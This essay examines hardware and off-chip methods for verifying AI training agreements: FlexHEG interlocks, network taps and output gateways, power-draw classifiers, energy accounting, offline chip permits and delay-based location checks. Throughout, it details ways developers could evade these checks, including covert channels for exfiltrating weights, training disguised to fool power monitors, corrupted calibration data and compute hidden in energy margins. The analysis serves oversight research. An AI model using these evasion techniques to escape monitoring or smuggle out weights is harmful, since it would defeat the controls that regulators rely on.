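Petrie and Aarne propose an audit as one remedy. The interlock would record the hash of all incoming data, and an auditor would later confirm that they had inspected data with that hash, perhaps by examining random samples, and found that people had produced it. Small amounts of data could enter without explanation if the log kept a running total. But many developers now train partly on text generated by other models, so a licence would have to ban that text or require a count of the operations used to produce it.

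The alternative is to accept only data above a minimum age, as proven by an auditor or a public blockchain. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ FLOP and data had to be three months old, a developer would need 10 successive runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Petrie and Aarne put the total delay at 30 months or more, but ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the minimum is closer to 27 months plus training time. The delay would slow down a developer starting its first run, but it wouldn't stop one that had trained an agent a year earlier, because that agent's weights would already be old enough to pass. For a predictor licence, the audit therefore matters much more than the delay.

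If the developer can export unencrypted weights, it can continue training them on other machines. Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting the weights so that only approved FlexHEG devices can run them. This would extend the protection beyond training but also prevent the developer from releasing its predictor for general use.

### Who can change the rules

Once the devices are in use, a regulator might need to change the definition of predictive training or fix a flaw in the checking software. The Guarantee Processor would therefore accept updates, but only with signatures from at least k of n authorised parties. It would hash the new firmware, check each signature against its list of public keys, ignore repeated signatures from the same party and install the update once it had k valid signatures.

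Any k of the n parties can together impose an update, and any n − k + 1 can block one. With five states and a threshold of three, three states could force a rule on the other two. If all five had to agree, no state could be forced to accept a rule, but any one of them could block an urgent security fix. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a large majority for new firmware and a smaller one for adjusting a number within fixed limits. An update could also change the voting rule itself, so such updates should probably have the highest threshold.

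Updates can be voluntary for a licence that relies on verification, because the certificate would record which version of the rules the device had used and the regulator could reject old versions. Compulsory updates would require a way to disable the accelerator, which would give the people who sign updates much more power over its owner.

### Backdoors and open design

A state might worry that a rival had hidden a backdoor in the Guarantee Processor to spy on its AI programme, shut down its chips or evade the checks. Aarne and Petrie (2025) take this risk seriously in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A weakness in a physical enclosure could be even harder to spot, because physical security is less mature than cryptography.

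Their main answer is to publish the design, so that experts from each side could review it and its designers would have to justify every choice. The Guarantee Processor suits this better than an Nvidia accelerator does, because it can be smaller and simpler, and its owner can publish the design without revealing trade secrets. Dalrymple, in *flexHEG* (2025), also argues that programmers can create software without exploitable bugs, and cites a project that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2013 to 2017. For the hardware, Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly selected chips and comparing them with the published design, which is essential because a factory could make chips that differ from it.

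If the two sides still couldn't agree on a design, each could build its own processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching flaw in the other. However, either side could sabotage the accelerator by making its own processor give a different output.

The duplicate hardware would also cost more. Aarne and Petrie think an increase from, say, 5% to 10% of the accelerator's cost wouldn't make the design unworkable. But elsewhere they estimate that extra costs become a significant burden at about 5% for a developer complying with regulations, or 20% with high-level support. By that standard, duplicate processors are more realistic under a treaty that governments strongly support than under an ordinary licensing law.

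### Prototypes and the 2027 goal

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. The prototypes they and their colleagues described were far from ready for such deployment. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but they didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned an existing prototype that used detailed power measurements. Such measurements could help identify workloads, but alone they can't provide the compute graph or control the accelerator's data. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still called FlexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules".

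The development plans also leave little chance of meeting the goal. Petrie and Aarne's roadmap has a budget of $10 million to $100 million and four projects, with these estimates of the work involved:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee Processor | 12–44 |
| Accurate compute graphs | About 24 |
| Automatic checks | 14 or more |

The total is at least 52 person-years and could exceed 92. Petrie and Aarne thought deployment might take two to four years if the parts proved easy to integrate with existing hardware. Counting from April 2025, that would mean deployment between spring 2027 and spring 2029.

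An essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype that works in realistic conditions. Industry would then have to turn the prototype into a product. If the programme started in late 2026, it would produce the prototype in late 2029. Unless engineers have moved much faster since mid-2025 than these plans assumed, FlexHEG will miss the 2027 goal, and many of the data centres it was meant for will open without it.

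## Network taps and power sensors owned by the verifier

A verifier could measure the data and electricity passing through the cables connected to the chips, without modifying the chips. This might provide evidence sooner than FlexHEG could. If the verifier owns the measuring equipment, it doesn't have to trust the chips' manufacturer, and the developer can't falsify the readings by changing the software on its own machines.

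Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat network taps and physical sensors as two of six "layers" of verification. A third is the security features built into chips, and the rest rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, fully developed, could verify an agreement alone, so a flaw in one wouldn't ruin the whole scheme. Their RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and considers projects that use thousands of accelerators for months. They think off-chip devices could be the best way to verify existing hardware, because engineers could fit some versions around chips that aren't secure themselves. But they expect that states could get around both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until research has advanced a good deal.

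### Recording traffic and rerunning the work

A network tap copies data as it travels along a cable. Baker and colleagues propose that taps vetted by both sides intercept the data that accelerators send one another. The verifier could then compare this traffic with the developer's account of the run. The volume would be large because accelerators exchange gradients at every step. If 1,000 accelerators each sent 400 gigabits a second, the taps would copy 50 terabytes a second, or about 125 million terabytes over a 29-day run. That is too much to store, but the taps could hash all the traffic and keep complete copies of a small random sample.

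The gradients in the sample would look like random numbers to an inspector, so the verifier has to repeat the declared computation and check whether it produces the same traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this kind of analysis on a small, separate cluster that both sides can physically secure. The developer would load the code, data and starting weights for a randomly chosen segment, and the cluster would rerun it. Ideally, the cluster would reveal only whether the traffic matched. This arrangement would assure the verifier that nobody had rigged the rerun and the developer that nobody had copied its weights.

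The trusted cluster needn't be large. If a training run used 1,000 H100s for a month, replaying 1% of it within the same month would take about 10 H100s. Memory sets a slightly higher minimum. Training often needs about 16 bytes per weight, including gradients and optimiser state, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 1.1 terabytes, or 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which would fit in two ordinary servers. But results from a smaller cluster would probably match the original only approximately, unless the developer's software gave identical results on any number of chips.

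Baker and colleagues want researchers to work out how efficiently a given cluster could run a given workload and how much power it should use, which would make it harder for a developer to understate the cluster's speed. They list two harder problems as unsolved: establishing from the traffic between accelerators that a cluster ran only the declared workload, and detecting code and data that a developer has designed to pass a partial rerun dishonestly. Ordinary taps also miss data that never leaves a server or rack, as does FlexHEG's network-card version. Baker and colleagues say the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip, which would remove much of their advantage over FlexHEG.

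### Controlling what leaves the data centre

A simpler option is to tap only the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. The developer could still train a forbidden model inside, but it would have trouble getting the model out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway device for this purpose. It would handle outgoing data as follows:

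1. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender can choose freely. A developer could otherwise use them to send messages. For example, the choice among about 28,000 port numbers can carry nearly 15 bits for each new connection.
2. The replacement values come from a "coin flip" between the two sides. Each side commits to a random number before either reveals one, and the device combines them, so neither side controls the result.
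3. The device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
4. The device hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes.

The verifier can later pick some of the hashes and ask the developer for the data behind them. A secure facility would rerun the computation to confirm that the declared work produced that data.

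The main attraction of this design is that the two sides never have to trust the same processor. Optical splitters divide the light in a fibre, so each side gets a copy of what the other's equipment transmits but can't interfere with the original. The developer can confirm that the verifier receives only correct hashes, and the verifier can confirm that the device used the agreed random numbers. By contrast, FlexHEG's designers have to either convince rival states that a single processor has no backdoor or install a processor from each side.

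Hashes can still leak secrets if they cover too little data. A chatbot often sends its answer one token at a time, and a typical model has about 200,000 possible tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each message or hashing many messages together.

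They also estimate how much a developer could smuggle past the device:

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Small variations in the text that models generate | 40 megabits a second | Make the models' output exactly reproducible |
| The number of packets sent in each 10-millisecond window | About 1,900 bits a second on one fast link | Fix the number of packets for each connection |
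| Faked hardware failures that cut answers short | About 1,000 bits a day | Look for unusual failure rates |

The order in which packets from different connections leave the building could carry much more information than the number of packets, so the device would also impose a fixed order. The largest channel in the table comes from the numerical tolerance that any rerun needs. The estimate assumes 200,000 GPUs generating text at full speed, with the developer controlling all of it. At 40 megabits a second, a 140-gigabyte checkpoint would get out in less than eight hours.

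A licensed training run should be easier to contain, because it has no customers to answer. Training data goes in, and little needs to come out except logs and the finished weights, so the regulator could block almost everything else. The finished weights would then be the best place to hide data. If the checks ignored the last bit of each weight, a model with 70 billion weights could carry 8.75 gigabytes of hidden data, enough for a second model with more than 4 billion weights. The regulator could destroy most of the hidden data by requiring the developer to randomise those last bits before release.

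A forbidden agent could also be useful without leaving the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues don't restrict hidden messages coming in, and they accept that very short messages will always get out, so a developer could send questions to an agent inside and receive brief answers. They say preventing this would take other evidence about what the accelerators are doing.

Nobody has built the device yet. The only measured speed comes from a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs streaming answers to customers would send out 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second, over 8,000 times as much. The gap is probably less serious than it looks, since other researchers have built hardware that rewrites packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues also calculate that circuits able to hash 410 gigabits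 a second would fill about 13% of a programmable chip that costs around $4,000. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The harder requirement is that the device must be the only way for data to leave. Cankaya and colleagues leave the physical monitoring to others, and a developer that controls the building might send data out by radio, through the power lines or even with heat.

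### Telling training from inference by its power use

Researchers have tried to recognise training from its power use, measured inside the chip, at the chip's power cable and at the building's supply.

Nvidia GPUs already report their power use, temperature, memory use and other readings through built-in counters. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. A classifier based on these readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then designed disguises for training and improved the classifier in response. Its accuracy on new disguises averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% including attacks designed with access to earlier classifiers, and fell as low as 43% on the hardest cases. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of training spread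 over several GPUs, though no test used more than eight.

The readings do not slow anything down or reveal code, data or weights. But they reach the verifier through software that the developer controls, so a developer could invent them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a protected hardware mechanism prevents this, so their method needs a trustworthy chip, as remote attestation does.

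Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, removed that dependence by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. The probe senses the current's magnetic field, which they sampled 10 million times a second. They recorded 930 ordinary traces of five seconds each, covering 17 language models during training and inference and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief fall in current when the GPU updates the weights, because this step mostly involves moving data to and from memory.

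They then recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four different ways. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but only 48 to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the brief fall in current raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. By design, the rule caused no false alarms on the recordings used to set it, but it caused some on others.

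All four disguises also reduced training speed, by 28 to 69% in the measured cases. At those speeds, a prohibited post-training stage of 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100s would take four to nine days instead of three, which would give a verifier more time to notice it.

These results come from a single GPU, and 97% accuracy isn't enough for continuous monitoring. A day contains 17,280 five-second periods, so a 3% error rate would mean about 500 mistakes per GPU a day. A verifier would have to wait for several suspicious readings in a row before it investigated.

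The developer also has reason to worry about the probe, because Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier research that used similar physical measurements to recover the architecture and weights of neural networks. A developer would probably insist that the raw readings stay in a sealed device that reports only alarms. The classifier was still about 95% accurate with 38,000 samples a second, so the probe could sample much more slowly, but it might not leak less as a result.

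A single meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install than 1,000 probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies this option with simulated data. In most large training runs, all the accelerators compute at the same time and then wait while they exchange gradients, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or networks slow down, and the paper's detector tracks these changes. With only two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of five-minute periods of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

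Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways to hide the rhythm, and only one made detection much harder. The most effective version of that method hid 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector still caught 87% of such runs, with false alarms in about one run in 1,000. In a small training experiment, this version also required 93% more computing to reach the same result. The researchers haven't tested the detector on a real data centre. They note that a developer could smooth out the rhythm with a large battery between the accelerators and the meter. The verifier could respond by putting a second meter on the battery, which would have to charge and discharge in the same rhythm.

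All three detectors look for training, so they would raise alarms throughout a licensed run. They could still be useful wherever the licence allows no training, such as on a developer's other clusters or on the licensed one after the run has finished.

### Looking for anything undeclared

During the licensed run, the verifier would do better to look for any departure from the declared work. It would record the power use of each permitted activity and later investigate anything that looked different. Scher and Thiergart suggested this approach. Kimpson tested it on one H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), using the same kind of probe as Gargiulo and Kulp.

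Software was fitted to recordings of the permitted activities, which were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. It then scored every later five-second period by how unusual it was. A separate set of recordings was used to set the score that would trigger an alarm. Although the software was given no examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the training periods, including those disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid 188 episodes of training, some only five seconds long, within ordinary inference. The software detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

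It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, a rate that would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day across 1,000 GPUs. The GPU was idle for most of those hours and spent less than half an hour generating text, which is too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour on a busy GPU.

The method depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. If the verifier leaves out an activity completely, the mistake is obvious. When Kimpson recorded only text generation, the monitor was in alarm almost the whole time the GPU was idle. Other mistakes are much harder to notice. When he left idle time out of the recordings the software learned from but included it in those that set the alarm level, the level rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

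A dishonest developer could cause a similar failure on purpose. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, and the monitor stopped detecting the hidden training that most resembled inference. He therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording and later test the monitor with known violations. The test violations must be subtle, because the corrupted monitor still detected ordinary training.

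Recordings also go out of date. In a small test, a monitor based on a few minutes of recorded text generation flagged 29% of the same activity on other days. Using recordings from several days solved this problem in the main experiment, which lasted less than a week and used a model with only 168 million weights.

A classifier built to recognize training doesn't avoid these difficulties. Kimpson tested the two that Gargiulo and Kulp had published on his own recordings from an H200. The one fitted to examples of disguised training detected all the hidden training that ran alongside inference, but it also classified every recording of prompt-reading as training. The other made few such errors but completely missed the best-hidden run.

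For a licensed predictor, the permitted activities would include predictive training, tests, checkpoints and idle time. A long period of text generation for reinforcement learning might then stand out. Kimpson's monitor could tell training from text generation when generation was the permitted activity, so the reverse might work too, though he didn't test it. The verifier would also need a clean recording of the licensed training. The jointly trusted cluster could provide one if power readings from its chips matched those from the developer's chips closely enough.

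An alarm by itself would show only that the GPU did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. For example, a developer might set off the alarm by changing its batch size halfway through the run.

### How much hidden work a power reading can rule out

A verifier could also try to account for all computing work by measuring electricity use. If it knew how much energy the declared work needed, any extra would suggest hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how well this would work against a developer that tries to cheat.

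The energy an operation uses varies. On an Nvidia A100, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the variation came from the number format, but the values of the numbers alone could nearly double the energy used. A developer could do the declared work in the way that uses the least energy, claim that it used more, and use the difference for hidden work.

Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, also as a share of capacity, can't exceed the smaller of two limits:

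- energy: [h(r₁ − r₀) + e] ÷ r_c
- time: γ(1 − h)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, and r_c is the least a hidden operation could use. The uncertainty in non-computing energy use, divided by the chip's capacity, is e. The chip's speed in the hidden work's number format, divided by its speed in the declared work's format, is γ. As h rises, uncertainty about the declared work's energy use can hide more undeclared energy use, but the chip has less time for other work.

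For an A100, the worst case comes when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. The hidden work could then equal 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared format. It can exceed that capacity because work in 8-bit integers can run twice as fast as the declared work in 16-bit numbers. Real schedules may never reach this upper limit, but in a test Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

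The limit falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. The last column of the table applies their results to 1,000 H100s over 29 days, which could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed. This assumes that H100s behave like A100s.

| What the verifier knows or assumes (each row adds to those above) | Largest hidden share of capacity | Hidden operations on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
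| The energy that the declared work needs, from rerunning it | 0.34 | 8.5 × 10²³ |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as running real language-model layers | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| The chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²³ |

Even the last row leaves room for a prohibited post-training stage of 10²³ FLOP. The table's values are worst cases over all values of h. For a run that uses 40% of capacity, as in the earlier examples, the formula gives 0.048 under the same conditions, or about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, still slightly over the limit. If the verifier could assume that hidden work used 16-bit numbers, as training normally does, the first two rows would fall to 0.66 and 0.23.

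The second row is also less realistic than it looks. Rerunning the work gives the correct energy use only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, because the voltage, and therefore the energy each operation uses, changes with the clock speed. No available method lets the verifier check the clock speed independently. Without one, Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the limit stays at about 1. They also read the energy use from the chip's own counter. A meter outside the chip would also measure cooling and other losses, which would loosen the limit.

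Energy readings are therefore a poor way to account for all of a cluster's activity. They can reveal a large mismatch, such as a supposedly idle building drawing full power, but a developer could hide a prohibited training stage whose energy use falls well within the margin of error.

### Predictive training and reinforcement learning

The power studies don't show that a sensor can distinguish predictive training from reinforcement learning. The only training Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was fine-tuning of existing models. Their inference recordings covered only the processing of whole prompts, not the word-by-word generation that reinforcement learning relies on, so their 97% accuracy doesn't apply to this distinction. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their 867 training runs, and neither Kimpson's experiment nor the simulated data centre included any.

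There is some reason to expect a difference when the model generates its own training data on the monitored chips, because the run would then include long periods of text generation. Kimpson's monitor could distinguish text generation from prompt-reading. When he left prompt-reading out of the recordings of permitted work, the monitor flagged all of it.

The computer logs example would probably show no such difference, because the chips would perform the same operations as for any other text. In one of Kimpson's experiments, the GPU calculated every update to the weights and then discarded it, so the model learned nothing. The monitor still flagged this run, just as it flagged real training.

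Testing the more hopeful case would take little new equipment. A researcher could use the same probe and GPU to record one model while it trains on fixed text and again while it learns from its own scored answers, then have a second team try to disguise one kind of training as the other.

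## Operating licences and location checks built into chips

Offline licensing would let an accelerator run only while it held a signed permit with some allowance left. The chip would halt by default when the allowance ran out, whereas a power sensor can only alert a verifier to undeclared work. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) credits offline licensing to two January 2024 reports, one by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security and one by Kulp and colleagues for RAND. Petrie's own design is mainly meant to enforce export controls, since a smuggled or stolen chip would soon become useless.

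The method is called offline because the chip doesn't need an internet connection. The owner can email the chip's identification number to the regulator and load the file the regulator sends back.

### How a chip checks its permit

Petrie's example permit is a small file that names one chip, has its own serial number and allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. After its usual startup checks, the chip does the following:

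1. It looks in its memory for a permit with a valid signature, the chip's own identification number and a higher serial number than any permit it has used before.
2. If it finds none, it refuses to compute and requests one.
3. If it finds one, it records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
4. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

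Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip has been in use. The example permit would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an H100. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes permits that instead allow a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip shuts down or continues at reduced capacity.

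An owner might try to use a permit twice by restoring the chip's memory to an earlier state. Petrie's preferred defence is to record used permits in fuses, which nobody can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If each permit used one fuse and 100 were free, a chip with a four-year life would need permits that lasted about two weeks. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number whenever it needed a permit, and accept only a permit that contained that number and the regulator's signature. This method needs no fuses, but the regulator would have to answer quickly.

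Physical attacks on the meter or the halting mechanism are harder to prevent. Petrie accepts that a firmware-only version would be vulnerable to them, though he thinks attackers would struggle to repeat delicate work reliably on thousands of chips. A licensed developer with its own building and engineers would have a better chance than a smuggler, so the chips would probably need protective enclosures too. In 2024 Petrie estimated that existing chips could support the firmware version within a year. No AI chipmaker appears to have adopted it since.

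### Making renewal depend on evidence

A regulator can attach conditions to each new permit. Petrie suggests asking owners what they use their chips for and where, requiring attestation that they have used up earlier permits, and refusing permits for chips that inspectors can't find.

A predictor licence could require evidence about the run itself. Every few days the developer would submit its training log, and the verifier would replay random segments and investigate any alarms from the power sensors. The regulator would sign the next permits only if the results were satisfactory. Without new permits the cluster would stop, so the developer would have a strong reason to provide evidence on time.

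The permits would have to be short. On the cluster of 1,000 H100s in the earlier examples, one of Petrie's week-long permits per chip would cover about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the draft treaties' limit for post-training. Each permit would have to last less than three days to keep one round below that limit. If the regulator examined the evidence from one period while the chips ran through the next, a developer could cheat for two periods before its permits ran out, so each permit should last less than a day and a half.

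Spare permits would weaken this control. In Petrie's design, a chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off, and ideally it could store several permits so that its work isn't interrupted. But a developer with ten spare permits for each chip could keep working for ten more periods after the regulator refused to renew. The size of this reserve determines how much forbidden training an overt adversary could still do.

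The permit specifies a chip and an allowance but doesn't record what the chip computed. The chip uses up clock cycles in the same way whether it is training a predictor or running reinforcement learning. Petrie expects the firmware to be simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the chip wouldn't have to distinguish between types of work. That makes offline licensing easier to build, but it also means that all evidence about the workload has to come from elsewhere.

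### Measuring distance by signal delay

A regulator may also want to know whether a chip is where its owner claims. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says satellite positioning works poorly for this because the signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls. The article describes an alternative in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The message should include a nonce, as in remote attestation.

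Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ c × t ÷ 2,

where t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore receives its signed reply after 5 milliseconds. The signals can have covered at most 1,500 km in total, so the chip is at most 750 km from Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. The true distance is probably well under 750 km, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre and network equipment adds further delay.

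A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. If the reply took 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, far enough to be in Shenzhen, but a chip still in Malaysia might reply that slowly over a congested network. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. A relay in Malaysia wouldn't help a smuggler, because it would still have to get the signature from the chip in Shenzhen. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's private key and sign the replies near the server.

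A location check also requires the chip to sign much faster than it does for a full attestation report, or some way to leave the signing time out of the measurement. Full reports took about a second in Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests, and light travels about 300,000 km in that time.

Using several servers in different places can narrow down a chip's location, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back through fibre. An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always neighbouring countries, since the Malaysian city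 of Johor Bahru is less than 20 miles from central Singapore. It is also too coarse to show which of two nearby buildings a chip is in.

The method looks cheap. Transformer cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The institute also estimates that a global system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on Nvidia H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers, so the system might need fewer new ones.

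### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install a program on their servers that collects GPU readings and estimates the GPUs' location, partly from how long they take to communicate with Nvidia's servers. HWSW's *Nehezíti az Nvidia a chipcsempészek dolgát* reported at the time that the tool was optional for customers.

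On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States. They must use it to show the US Commerce Department's auditors which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery but gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties.

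Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a number that one very large data centre can hold. The tool works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. However, it checks cryptographic attestation only on the two newer generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An auditor using the tool would therefore have weaker evidence that an H100 was genuine, although the chip itself can produce signed reports.

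Published accounts disagree about who receives the data. TecnoAndroid describes a cloud service that Nvidia runs, whereas TechCrunch, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, reported that the tool does not provide data directly to Nvidia. TechCrunch added that the tool can't identify smuggled chips on its own. A smuggler has no reason to install the program, so auditors would have to compare the chips that respond with sales records and investigate the missing ones.

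### The Chip Security Act and Foster's proposal

Some American lawmakers want to make such checks a legal requirement. Eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track exported advanced AI chips or monitor inventories of them, to prevent their diversion to countries such as China.

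By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include it in the annual defence bill, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg reporter Eastland. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

The Act might not lead to any change in the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, which may differ from the final text. That version allows software, firmware, hardware or physical security measures. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose its requirement, and it could choose to require only periodic audits of the owner's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating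 equipment before the auditors arrived.

The Act would help officials locate chips but not disable them. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who once designed chips as a physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill that would go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up. According to Infobae, he has now told MIT Technology Review that he will introduce a proposal in 2027 to require licences to operate advanced processors. Each chip would have to verify its licence before going online.

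Foster's proposal seems to be the closest any American lawmaker has come to offline licensing, though its purpose is to prevent smuggling. To limit what an approved owner can do, the licences would also have to expire, as Petrie's permits do. The proposal may also meet legal resistance. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that a draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. If a similar rule became law, Foster would have to specify how an owner could contest the refusal of a licence.

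### Feasibility and backdoors

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account.

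An earlier letter from trade associations argued that companies should validate the technology at global scale before any law required it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, replies that this is circular because the associations also oppose the deployment that would validate it. It points to the working prototypes on H100s and to Nvidia's statement that software-based location checks were "technically feasible to develop". According to Infobae, CSET concluded in September 2026 that checking location by signal delay would also be the cheapest option under the Act.

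Nvidia's November announcement is strong evidence that tracking is feasible, at least for customers who cooperate. But use by willing customers doesn't show whether the tool can withstand a determined smuggler, let alone a state that can open the chips, so the association's word "untested" still seems fair on that point.

The other objection is that tracking could become a way to spy on chips or control them. In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied that they contained backdoors or kill switches, and said that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). According to Transformer, the company feared that it would lose overseas customers' trust if its chips were tracked in any way. Critics of the Act similarly argued that foreign buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

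Supporters of location checks argue persuasively that the checks don't create a backdoor. Signing a reply doesn't reveal the data a chip is processing or its exact position, and it doesn't give anyone the power to switch the chip off. Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence program can only read information from GPUs, and it has published the source code so that outsiders can check.

That answer doesn't work for operating licences, because they exist to let someone stop the chip. If an American regulator held the only signing key, a Chinese owner would reasonably regard even a published permit system as a kill switch. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction such as two-thirds of them. Under a two-thirds rule among three or more states, no single state could stop the chips by refusing to sign. The owner would also want to inspect the firmware for other ways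 to halt the chip, which would be easier with an open design like FlexHEG's than with Nvidia's closed one.

### Known chips, unknown workloads

For a predictor licence, these measures would help establish that the declared chips are genuine and in the declared place. They could also make it harder to hide other chips. An owner can ignore a request for a chip's location, but a chip that needed a permit would stop working unless its owner came forward to get one. Neither measure provides evidence of which code and data the chips used or which weights they produced. A developer could pass every location check, renew every permit and still run a prohibited reinforcement-learning stage on the same cluster.

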